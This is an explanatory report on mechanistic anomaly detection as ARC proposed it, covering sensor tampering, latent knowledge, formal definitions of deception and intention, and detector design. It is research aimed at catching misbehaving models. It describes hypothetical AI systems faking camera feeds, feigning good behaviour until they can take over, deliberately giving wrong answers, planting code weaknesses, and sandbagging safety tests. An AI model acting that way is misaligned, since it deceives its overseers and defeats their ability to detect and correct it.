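# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a substitute for defining deception and goals

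## The problem of hidden misbehaviour and the proposal in outline

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed method for catching dangerous behaviour in AI systems by examining how a model produces an output as well as the output itself. People first gather examples on which they are confident the model behaved acceptably. They then look for the mechanisms inside the model that explain its behaviour on those examples, and flag any later output that the model produces through other mechanisms. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems doing what their operators intend. Christiano described it in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

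Much of the method's appeal is that people could build a detector without defining deception or working out what a model's goals are. Whether they could avoid those definitions entirely, or would need them at a later step, depends on how the proposal is carried out.

### Sensor tampering and latent knowledge

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, robbers try to steal it, and developers have trained a model to predict what the cameras will show after any plan. A planning program searches possible plans and picks one for which the model predicts the cameras will still show the diamond in place.

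Some of the plans that pass this test keep the diamond in the vault, but others tamper with the cameras and let the robbers take it. The predicted pictures look alike, so the planning program has no basis for choosing the first kind and may well choose the second. Xu gave a small example in July 2023, when he explained the proposal to Daniel Filan, host of the interview podcast AXRP. There are five levers, and each costs a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each switch on a different sensor that indicates a diamond. The cheapest plan that satisfies both sensors is to pull only the last two levers, which costs two dollars and leaves the wall unbuilt.

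This is sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the measured situation good. Xu told Filan that the diamond always stands for a human who is happy, healthy and alive. In the extreme case, an AI system would have interfered with every camera and heartbeat monitor, so a single survivor with access to all of them could not tell whether anyone else was alive.

A model that correctly predicts a doctored picture probably represents the doctoring internally, because the picture depends on it, and this gives some hope of getting the model to report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how developers could train such a model to report what it "knows" about events off camera. "Knows" here means only that the model represents those events. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it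 internally represents as true, including what people cannot check.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why the obvious approach, asking the model questions and rewarding correct answers, can fail even if nobody ever rewards a wrong answer. They distinguish truthfulness, which is giving the correct answer, from honesty, which is giving the answer that the model's own picture of the world makes most probable. Eliciting latent knowledge requires honesty, since no model is right about everything.

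One of their examples is a model trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, a model that reports whether the code works and a model that predicts what the engineer would say both get perfect scores. Their answers differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training data contain no such code. In the vault example, the corresponding worry is a model that answers "is the diamond still there?" by predicting what a person watching the cameras would believe.

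Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable models may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and their pattern is learnable, every fully capable model imitates the evaluator. The first result does not estimate how often the imitator would be produced, and it covers only training methods that select models by their behaviour. Two models that behave identically on every training example can still differ internally, and the proposal tries to use that difference.

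### Deceptive alignment

In the vault example, the system aims at a good-looking picture and gets one in the wrong way. Deceptive alignment is a different problem, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves an aim it will later pursue against its developers' wishes. Xu roughly describes such a model as an AI system that constantly checks, "Will I get away with murder?" Throughout training the answer is no, and the system behaves impeccably. After release it meets a situation in which the answer is yes. More tests of the same sort would not have helped the developers, because the answer would have been no in each one.

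In Christiano's example, developers train a model to predict videos, but training happens to produce one that selects whatever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. On the training examples, accurate prediction is the best way for the model to survive, so it predicts accurately. Once in use, it deliberately gives wrong answers when they would help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips. The example is deliberately fanciful, but the problem requires only a model whose good record in training depends on a calculation that can come out differently later.

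Filan remarked that alignment researchers had usually treated these two failures separately. Xu replied that they might be less different than people had supposed, because in both the AI system selects its actions through a different mechanism from the one it used in training. A detector could then look for that change without checking whether the system was "being deceptive" or "hacking the sensors". Xu said this might or might not be easier.

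### The proposal in symbols

Christiano states the problem with a function, a set of examples and a new input. The function, f, takes an input and returns a number. It combines the model with some property of the model's output, so that in the vault f could be 1 when the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera and 0 when it does not. D is the trusted set, the examples on which people are confident that the model's behaviour was acceptable. The new input is x*. Across D the value of f goes up and down around an average, E[f], and on the new input it differs from that average by

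f(x*) − E[f].

The question is how much of this difference is due to the reasons that explain why f varies on D, which Christiano calls the "normal" reasons. A reason is, roughly, a mechanism in the model's own computation. This report uses "usual reason" to mean the mechanism, or set of mechanisms, that explains a behaviour on the trusted set.

Suppose, as Xu does, that a diamond is present in half of the training cases. If D is like that and the model predicts well, E[f] is 0.5. On a new input where the model predicts a diamond on camera, f(x*) is 1, so the difference is 0.5. The difference is the same size whether the model predicts a diamond that stays where it was or a doctored camera, but its source might distinguish the two. On the trusted set, f rises and falls with whether the model represents a diamond in front of the lens. If the same thing accounts for the 1 on the new input,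 the usual reason explains the whole 0.5. If the 1 depends on a part of the model that represents a screen or a false video feed, the usual reason explains little or none of the difference, and the detector should raise a flag.

Christiano also describes a heist to show how the usual reason for an image can stop applying while the image stays the same. The diamond normally looks steady on camera because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Between two frames of video, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake. The image does not change, but it is now steady because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. The usual reason would fail even if the replica were perfect down to the atom. A diamond's atoms ordinarily stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to shift them, but the heist is an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to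 leave the arrangement unchanged. Christiano suspects that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while the usual reason still explains why it appears on camera. He offers this as an intuition about a thought experiment and does not prove it.

The paperclip model is a harder case because its good and bad behaviour involve the same parts of the network. Christiano hopes that its answers still vary for different reasons when it behaves well and when it rebels. On the trusted set, they vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed; in the rebellion, they vary because the strategy behind them varies. He claims only that a good enough detector might tell these apart.

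After the detector flags an output, the developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano notes that this will not always work, because in some settings even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and in others people could not judge the flagged output however long they looked at it.

### How it differs from ordinary anomaly detection

Engineers have long used anomaly detection without looking at mechanisms. In Xu's example, the managers of a widget factory cannot say exactly what makes a widget bad, but they know that the average widget is good. They therefore measure several properties of each widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more of them. The corresponding method for an AI system would measure its inputs or outputs and flag the unusual ones. This would do little to detect tampering, because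 a well-doctored picture gives the same measurements as a genuine one.

Christiano's detector would instead look for outliers in how f handles the input, since a model can handle an unusual input in the usual way. Suppose a model learned to add in training and then receives two numbers larger than any it has seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm, Xu would not want them flagged, although a detector that measured only the inputs might well flag them.

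A model can also produce the same output through different mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in it and that appears only on certain trigger inputs. The classifier can label an image "airplane" because it has responded to the features of an airplane, or because the image carries a checkerboard pattern that serves as the trigger. Some backdoors use changes to the image too slight for a person to notice, so the input and the label can both look ordinary, and only the mechanism connecting them is abnormal. Keenan and colleagues credit Christiano and Xu with the problem and set it up in much the same way. A defender has the trained model and a trusted set, and must decide whether the output on a new input came from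 mechanisms consistent with that set.

### Where the proposal came from, and the worst case

The idea goes back to the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, in which Christiano and colleagues used a kind of game to look for a solution. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" tries to construct a case in which the strategy would work badly. Their top candidate for a solution was to examine why a model's answers are consistent, not merely whether they are. Over the following year, ARC shifted its work almost entirely to this approach.

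The game reflects an unusually strict standard. ARC announced the report as part of a plan for "solving alignment in the worst case". A method that works on today's models may depend on how those models happen to be organised internally, and later, more capable models may not be organised the same way. The builder therefore has to find a strategy that works however training shapes the model internally. Deceptive alignment is another reason for strictness, because a model that misbehaves only when it can succeed will do so in exactly the cases that a usually reliable detector misses. Christiano still welcomed experiments on real networks, which he thought might yield something practical even without a guarantee that it would keep working as models grew.

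The plan called for an exact notion of explanation that would apply to any model, and Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC did not yet have an adequate one. In mid-2023 Xu estimated a one-in-seven chance that everything would work out roughly as ARC hoped within about five years. He told Filan that the most likely outcome was getting nothing.

Christiano's outline has two steps, though carrying it out would require more than it describes. The first step is to find the usual reason for a regularity on a set of examples without sensor tampering. The second is to test on each new input whether that reason still applies.

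1. Choose the behaviour to explain, write it as a function f, and assemble the trusted set D.
2. Settle what counts as a reason, precisely enough for a computer to work with.
3. Find the reasons that explain how f behaves on D.
4. For each new input x*, work out how much of f(x*) − E[f] those reasons account for, and flag the output if they leave too much unexplained.
5. Separate harmful novelty from harmless novelty, since a model may do something for a new reason and still do it well.
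6. Test the detector on models whose hidden behaviour is already known to the testers.

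## What is gained by not defining deception or goals

To catch deception directly, developers would first need a definition of it that a program could check. Researchers have written such definitions, but these depend on definitions of belief, intention and agency, and all of them have hard cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to let developers skip this work.

### A formal definition of deception

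On a common philosophical account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Ward, Toni and colleagues turned this into a formal test in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the test and try it on two small games. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

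1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about φ; and
3. S does not believe φ.

The definitions of belief and intention refer only to behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if it would be willing to follow a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) were that outcome certain to happen anyway.

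In one of the games, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is, but T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gains 2 points if T leaves it alone, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Suppose T attacks only when S retreats. A weak S then scores 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends. Even if every S defended, nine out of ten defenders would be strong, so T does best to leave defenders alone.

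A weak S that defends is deceiving T about its strength. T believes that S is strong, because T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. S intends T not to attack, because S would go back to retreating when weak if T were certain never to attack. S also does not believe that it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak, and nothing it could observe about its strength would change its action. Oddly, this means that under the behavioural test S has no belief about its strength, even though it has seen that it is weak.

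Sahbane and colleagues wrote an algorithm that applies the definition by checking every possible situation in the game. It needs a causal model of the game, a known safe policy for comparison, and the proposition φ that S might be lying about. They warn that the exhaustive check might become intractable on larger problems. Someone monitoring a real AI system would also have to know which proposition to ask about, and a good deception may be about something nobody has thought of.

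### What it takes to have an intention

Intention is the hardest part of the definition, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) works it out in detail. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

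In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ another policy it could have followed, and U its utility, a number measuring how well things turn out for it. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it].

The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. Otherwise Bob could count as intending the car's destruction just because someone listed it alongside the money. The full definition restricts the outcomes to the circumstances in which the agent meant to bring them about.

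To use this inequality, an observer needs to know the agent's utility and its beliefs about what causes what. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version in which the observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the system finds the best policy whatever the observer changes, and prefers one policy to another only when the first is strictly better.

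In a trial of the behavioural test on GPT-4, a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. The model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

Another of their cases is much harder to classify. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was certain, so the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues give two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised them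 from the start, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The transcripts fit both readings, and choosing between them would require knowing how GPT-4 represented the request internally.

### What it takes to be an agent

These definitions apply only to agents, so they require a definition of an agent. Sahbane and colleagues take theirs from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

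Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. The mouse is an agent because it would change its rule for choosing a direction if an experimenter moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse could learn this from repeated trials. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

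A thermostat is harder to classify. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep operating it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it stops adapting when training ends.

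This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a finished model is deceiving its users. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 can still count as roughly adaptive because it adjusts to changes in its prompt, but they concede that it is unclear how far their assumptions hold for language models. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the variable a system is actually pursuing, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm will label the causes of the omitted variable as the goal.

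MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with some degree of competence, than by supposing that it chooses at random:

score = E[log probability of its choices, given the goal] − E[log probability, given random choice].

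A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions.

The score also depends heavily on which goals the researcher considers. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. A system strongly directed at a goal the researcher didn't consider could get a misleadingly low score. They therefore see a reason to study mechanisms even when the aim is to measure goals, since reverse-engineering the network might reveal which variables it pursues, but they judged in 2024 that such methods were still at an early stage.

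### Looser definitions and labelled examples

Some researchers avoid part of the difficulty by removing intention from the definition. The 2023 survey *AI Deception* counts an AI system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* calls the concept an open question and also sets mental states aside, but it requires that the false beliefs lead to outcomes aligned with the system's objectives. Both definitions still refer to what the behaviour promotes. To apply either one, someone must also know that the resulting belief is false, and people watching a doctored camera do not know this.

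Another way to avoid a written definition is to train a detector on labelled examples. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using one dataset in which instructions told the model to be honest or deceptive and another of simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

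The researchers set the alarm threshold so that one of their probes would flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, the probe detected between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses, but the researchers considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

Such figures are also hard to interpret. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that a fair test needs examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and argue that researchers do not yet have enough of them. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own. In the C-4 conversation, for example, a researcher could record everything GPT-4 wrote and still not know whether to label it deceptive, because that depends on what GPT-4 recognised and what it was trying to do. A probe trained on doubtful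 labels might learn to detect something that accompanies deception in the training examples, such as an instruction to lie, instead of deception itself.

### What a detector of changed mechanisms could do without

Mechanistic anomaly detection would not need examples of the behaviour that developers fear. Filan imagined an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50, and then tries to take over. Developers train it only up to day 40. Xu replied that any good explanation of its behaviour in training would have to mention that the check had always come out the same way. On day 50 the check comes out differently, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector flags the change. The developers need not know what the system does after day 50.

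Mechanistic anomaly detection still needs human judgement, because somebody has to vouch for the trusted set. That will often be easier than labelling deception. People can use cases they devised themselves, or check a few cases at great expense, and they only have to decide whether the behaviour was acceptable, not what the model believed. But if they include only cases simple enough to check, the detector has to work on harder cases unlike any in the trusted set.

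A single test might also catch very different failures. In ARC's 2022 outline, Christiano describes an AI system that predicts the world honestly but suspects that it is in a simulation. It concludes that whoever runs the simulation wants to influence systems like it and will probably introduce errors at key moments, so it predicts sensibly in ordinary conditions and goes badly wrong at those moments. A deception detector might well miss this, because the system believes its own predictions, and under the formal definition S cannot deceive T about something S believes. A detector of changed mechanisms could flag it, since reasoning about the simulation would not have driven the predictions on the trusted set.

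That is an advantage over a definition of deception, but so far only a theoretical one. Christiano calls most such failures even more speculative than deceptive alignment and recommends first finding out whether the method works for eliciting latent knowledge. The method would also catch all of these failures only if each one involves a change of mechanism that the detector can recognise.

People would not have to understand the explanation either. In the vault, a detector could flag a prediction that was determined by a part of the model outside the usual explanation, even if nobody knew that the part represents screens. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks usually want an explanation that people can understand, which is much more than the detector requires.

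However, a detector that works without anyone understanding the model can miss some problems. If a model has learned to imitate its human evaluator, as in the code-checking example of Friedl and colleagues, it usually answers by imitation and continues to do so when the evaluator is wrong. A detector that only looks for a change in the reason for the model's answers finds none. A person who could read an explanation of those answers might have spotted the imitation from the start.

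For ARC, the most important change is that the question becomes one about a computation. Developers could answer "why does the model predict a diamond?" by saying that they trained it to match reality, and in reality the diamond usually stays put. Christiano calls this a teleological explanation, one that refers to what a behaviour is for, or to what the system was trained to achieve or wants to achieve. He wants a mechanistic explanation instead, one that explains the behaviour by the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the distribution of its inputs. He argues that once the weights are known, the training history adds nothing to the explanation of what the model does. In principle, nobody has to decide whether the model is an agent, where its boundary lies or what it wants.

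So far, however, the definitions of deception, intention and agency are more exact than anything that would replace them. They are difficult to apply to a real model, but one can write them down and prove theorems about them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) whose author speaks only for himself, says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The author says that he cannot begin to explain how the method would work, and that it is mostly on the back burner, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Developers who choose this method would therefore be replacing definitions that are hard to apply with one that nobody has yet written. That makes sense only if defining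 "reason" for a neural network is easier than detecting deception in one.

### The price: different is not the same as bad

A flag means only that the model did something for a new reason. Xu gave the example of a model that has only ever seen dates before 2024. A detector that flags every change in something that was constant during training will raise an alarm when the year changes, even though the change is harmless. With a working definition of deception, developers could at least identify what was wrong with a flagged output. A later section discusses harmless novelty.

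The method also leaves open what the model should aim at. This matters because the main plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer relies on anomaly detection, which ARC's overview lists as optional. The plan is to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would cause a catastrophe, even if no test has ever produced one, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Like anomaly detection, this would work without examples of the bad behaviour, but somebody has to specify what counts as bad. In the overview, that specification is a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are.

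In the part headed "Aligned to What?", the author observes that no concise set of rules has ever captured morality well. He describes two ways of putting off the question. The AI system could defer to what its user will later want, or to its own guess about what an idealised future version of the user would want. He favours a modest form of the second, in which the system keeps the user safe and helps them learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves hard questions to their future self.

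Even this requires the system to take actions that the user will eventually judge to have made the world better, without influencing the user into that judgement. The author regards this as a technical problem with the same form as the vault problem, with the user's opinion in place of the camera. Anomaly detection might help here too, if it worked. He says that choosing what to align to is the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and he expects ARC to be unable to test its ideas about it for years.

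## Choosing the behaviour to explain and the trusted examples

Before building a detector, developers must decide what f measures and which examples go into the trusted set D. These choices determine which failures the detector can catch, and they can introduce assumptions about what the model is trying to do.

### Picking a behaviour

The behaviour has to be regular enough to need explaining. "The model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera" qualifies because, as ARC's outline points out, it corresponds to a very specific pattern of predictions. Millions of pixels are arranged into an image of a diamond, cameras at different angles show consistent views of it, and its position and appearance hardly change over time. If pixels were random, Xu told Filan, a diamond would practically never appear on camera. The simple explanation for why diamonds do appear is that the world contains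 objects, one of them is a diamond, and cameras record what is in front of them.

Developers must then decide how much of the system's computation to include in f. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, include the whole trained model and ask why it achieves a low loss, the measure of error that training reduces. In their example, a financial assistant buys stocks and moves money between accounts. It has a low loss on the trusted set because it makes good financial decisions, but on a new input its loss is low because it launders money in a way that the loss function does not detect.

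Developers can make this choice for any model with a loss function, without assuming anything about the model's aims. However, f then includes everything that goes into the assistant's decisions, so an honest investment strategy it has never used before might also count as a new reason. Xu wanted to run the test on something narrower.

### The policy, the predictor and the check

Xu divides the system that guards the vault into three parts:

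- a policy, π, which proposes an action;
- a predictor, P, which works out what the cameras would show after that action; and
- a check, C, a separate network that looks at the predicted images and reports whether they show a diamond.

If s is the situation and a is an action, developers can include the policy in the test or leave it out:

with the policy: f(s) = C(P(s, π(s)))

without the policy: f(s, a) = C(P(s, a)).

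Either way, the detector examines a prediction, so it can flag an anomaly before anyone carries out the plan. Filan had worried that it would do so only once everyone was dead and the sensors were giving false readings.

He then imagined the devil telling the system that it can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess, which the system has never had to think about. If f includes the policy, thinking about chess is part of the computation that leads to a diamond on camera, and the detector may well flag it. Xu hoped that this would not count as a new mechanism, but he called the hope "kind of iffy" because he had no exact notion of a mechanism.

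His other suggestion was to leave the policy out. The action then becomes part of the input, and the detector checks only whether the diamond would appear on camera for the usual reason if someone took that action. How the policy arrived at the action no longer matters. This only partly solves the problem, because winning a chess game is still an unusual way to keep a diamond in a vault. A later section discusses how a detector might accept unusual ways of protecting the diamond while still flagging unusual ways of making it appear on camera.

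Leaving the policy out means developers don't have to assume anything about its aims. There may not even be a policy. In Xu's example with the five levers, the lever positions go straight into the predictor, and a random search could choose among them. That search doesn't aim to deceive anyone, but the result is still sensor tampering.

However, leaving the policy out moves the assumption about aims to the predictor, which must now be honest. Filan pointed out that something trained to predict might be trying to fool its users, as the paperclip model does. Xu agreed that he was assuming a benign predictor and said this was unrealistic in various cases.

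### Finding the parts inside one network

Filan also objected that a real system may be a single network trained as a whole. To test the predictor and the check without the policy, developers would have to find those parts inside the network. That seems very close to working out the network's mechanisms, the problem they were trying to solve. Otherwise, they would have to build the system out of separate parts from the start.

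Xu replied that he was imagining neither. Developers could use their own predictor, separate from whatever the policy uses internally to predict the results of its actions. Their predictor would not have to be identical to the policy's, as long as it was at least as good.

Suppose the policy has learned that a certain command makes the cameras replay old footage, but the developers' predictor has not. Given a plan that includes the command, the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because it predicts that the diamond will be there. The usual reason fully explains this forecast, so the detector does not raise a flag, and the robbers take the diamond. To rule this out, developers would need to find out what the policy has learned, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. Xu recognised this gap but had no solution, and he told Filan that he did not find this particular hope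 very plausible.

He defended this by saying that he was deliberately working with unrealistic cases. He likes to imagine a network whose reasoning is already transparent, work out what a detector should do with it, and leave the complications of real networks for later. That is a reasonable way to study the problem, but it means that developers can choose between the two versions of f only for some systems. They can leave the search out of the test if they combine a search program with a separate predictor, as in ARC's vault, but if they train one network to look at a situation and act, they have no obvious place to divide it.

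### What people must know about the trusted set

ARC's outline assumes that whenever the diamond appears safe in the trusted set, it really is safe, and that the model's predictions on the set are reasonable. People could check the first assumption by opening the vault and looking.

The requirement for deceptive alignment is different, and Xu told Filan that the trusted set consists of scenarios in which the system has done nothing catastrophic, such as killing anyone. A model that schemes but has not yet acted, such as the one that plans to take over on day 50, meets this requirement on every training example, so the examples still qualify as trusted. A later section covers whether the detector could still catch a model that schemes throughout training.

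A large trusted set also puts an upper bound on how often the system misbehaves. Xu argued that if people have seen no disaster in a million examples, the rate of disasters cannot be much more than one in a million. This assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that people recognise a disaster when it happens. The second assumption is fair for an open rebellion but not for camera tampering.

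If the model was already doctoring cameras in some of the trusted examples, doctoring is part of the usual reason, and the detector may accept it later. Small subversive moves are especially worrying because people are more likely to miss them. Suppose a coding model occasionally leaves a slight security weakness in a program, and reviewers overlook it. The explanation of its "acceptable" behaviour then includes the mechanism that plants weaknesses. If the model later uses that mechanism to plant a serious one, the detector may find nothing new. One former ARC researcher doubts that any trusted set could be varied enough to be useful and still be free of such behaviour.

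Tampering can also enter the explanation without appearing in the examples. ARC acknowledges that even if no trusted example contains tampering, tampering may still have some probability under the distribution the examples came from. The best explanation of why diamonds appear on camera would then include tampering. ARC proposes preparing the set so carefully that all the bad mechanisms together account for no more than a tiny share of the behaviour, and then not relying on any mechanism that the detector could drop from the explanation while losing no more than that share. This threshold, which a later section explains, requires people to estimate an upper limit on tampering as well as check the examples one by one.

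### Comparing a trained policy with a random one

Being confident in the trusted set is hardest when the system that chose the actions was capable of tampering. Xu himself asked how you know that your clean set is clean if an AI system is always trying to make it look as though there is a diamond.

He suggested starting with a randomly initialised policy, a network that hasn't been trained yet. Its actions are incoherent, so it could not hack all the sensors. If the diamond appears on camera while this policy is running, the diamond is there. Developers could then ask whether the diamond appears on camera under the trained policy for the same reason as under the random one.

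This assumes something about what the random policy can do, but nothing about either policy's goals. That is an advantage because it is much easier to be sure that an untrained network is incompetent than that a trained one has good goals.

But a random policy that can't fake a diamond can't defend one either. The diamond survives only when nobody seriously tries to steal it, so the trusted examples would include no clever defences. When the trained policy builds a wall to stop a robber, the detector has to compare this with cases in which there was nothing to stop. Xu spoke of a sequence of policies, and partly trained ones could supply some of the missing cases. At some stage, though, training may produce a policy that is competent enough to tamper, and its examples can then no longer be trusted on the grounds that it is incompetent. Xu told Filan that the question was complicated and that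 he did not quite know what was going on there.

### Adding a sixth camera

A trusted set also goes out of date when people change their sensors. Filan imagined an AI system that improves the people who watch the cameras, by keeping them from falling ill or making them better at noticing small problems. This would change how the sensors behave and how closely their readings agree, so a detector might flag the improvement even though people want this sort of help.

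Xu started from a world in which the AI system protects people from threats, while people design and install every new sensor themselves. They could still ask the system for things that appeared in training. If a piece of iron was sometimes in front of them, for example, they could ask for iron to appear there again for the usual reason. He thought it would be much harder to ask for a better camera, and he was not sure whether this limitation mattered.

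If the system starts with five cameras and people add a sixth, the usual reason for "the diamond is there" still involves only the original five by default, so the system ignores the new camera when it chooses actions. To include it, people must provide a new trusted set in which all six cameras show the diamond. They could label these examples by using the first five cameras to check whether the diamond is there. Later they could upgrade the older cameras gradually too, always leaving some unchanged to check the rest.

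Xu said the danger is in upgrading every camera at once, because people might no longer know how their cameras work and couldn't check anything. He had not thought the procedure through and considered it mostly outside the scope of his work. The procedure makes no new assumption about the system's aims, but it carries forward any mistake in the original set. If the system has found a way to doctor the first five cameras without anyone noticing, people will use doctored pictures to label the examples for the sixth.

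### Using a slow model as the standard

ARC also studies a simpler problem called safe distillation, in which a trusted model, T, determines the right answer but is too slow for everyday use. Developers train a faster model, U, to do the same task, but they do not trust it. T and U give similar answers on the training examples. An anomaly is an input on which U's answer differs from the one T would have given, so nobody has to decide whether U's reasons are "different enough". The difficulty is detecting such inputs without running T.

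Christiano and colleagues would do this with a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical program that estimates a quantity from whatever arguments it is given. It works in two stages:

1. Find a set of arguments, Π, that explains why the average of (U(x) − T(x))² is small on D.
2. For a new input x*, run only U, and estimate T(x*) from Π and a record of everything that U computed.

Suppose both models score payments from 0 to 1 for fraud risk, and their scores usually differ by about 0.02. On a new payment, U gives 0.05. If the reason for their agreement still applies, the estimate of T's score should also be close to 0.05. If U has detected the fraud but gives a low score anyway, the estimator might pick this up from U's computation and put T's score at 0.9. The developers would then know not to rely on U. Because U was trained to match T, it may well contain the information needed to predict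 T's score even when U gives a different one.

Developers can apply this method without knowing anything about U's aims, but they need to trust T completely. Christiano and colleagues describe T as a model that people trust to be "aligned", for instance because they expect it to behave well on unfamiliar inputs. If T is itself a large neural network, the same question about aims arises for T, and somebody must answer it before developers can use the method.

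For some tasks, T can be an ordinary algorithm, which has no aims to worry about. One example is exhaustive search in chess, which considers every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and then picks a move that guarantees the best possible result. It is provably correct, but the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead, so nobody could run it from the start of a game.

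The former ARC researcher used this example in 2025 to argue that having T may not help much. Let U be a neural network that plays chess very well. U and the exhaustive search often choose the same move, and developers want to know when U deliberately plays a bad one. The vague plan at ARC, as he understood it, was to match parts of U with parts of T that do the same job, and use the matching parts of U to predict T's answer. He could not imagine finding such matches between U's activations and the steps of an exhaustive search. The easy explanation for their agreement, that both choose good moves, is teleological. It would remain just as true of the two programs in general while U was deliberately losing a particular game.

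He was also pessimistic about more realistic cases, where U might answer immediately while T writes out a long chain of reasoning, searches the web or consults people. Their agreement would then depend partly on what is on the web and how people tend to answer, which no precise mathematical statement about the two models would capture. He concluded that T makes it clear what an anomaly is but does little to help find one. Developers would still have to learn what is normal from examples.

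Safe distillation may still be possible, because Christiano and colleagues ask only for arguments that explain why the outputs are close, and such arguments might not need to match the models part by part. But they say that no existing method solves the problem, and that they have not yet found a satisfactory way to specify how the estimator should behave. The chess example is a demanding test for any future attempt because T is fully trusted and the definition of an anomaly is exact, which leaves only the need to explain why two very different computations give the same answer.

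## Choosing what counts as a reason

Once developers have a behaviour and a trusted set, they must decide what would count as a reason for the behaviour. The word usually applies to people, and philosophers of action distinguish the reason for which a person acts from the causes that explain the act. For example, if a man shouts at a colleague for arriving late, the lateness is his reason for shouting. Sleeping badly may also help explain why he shouted, but it isn't his reason.

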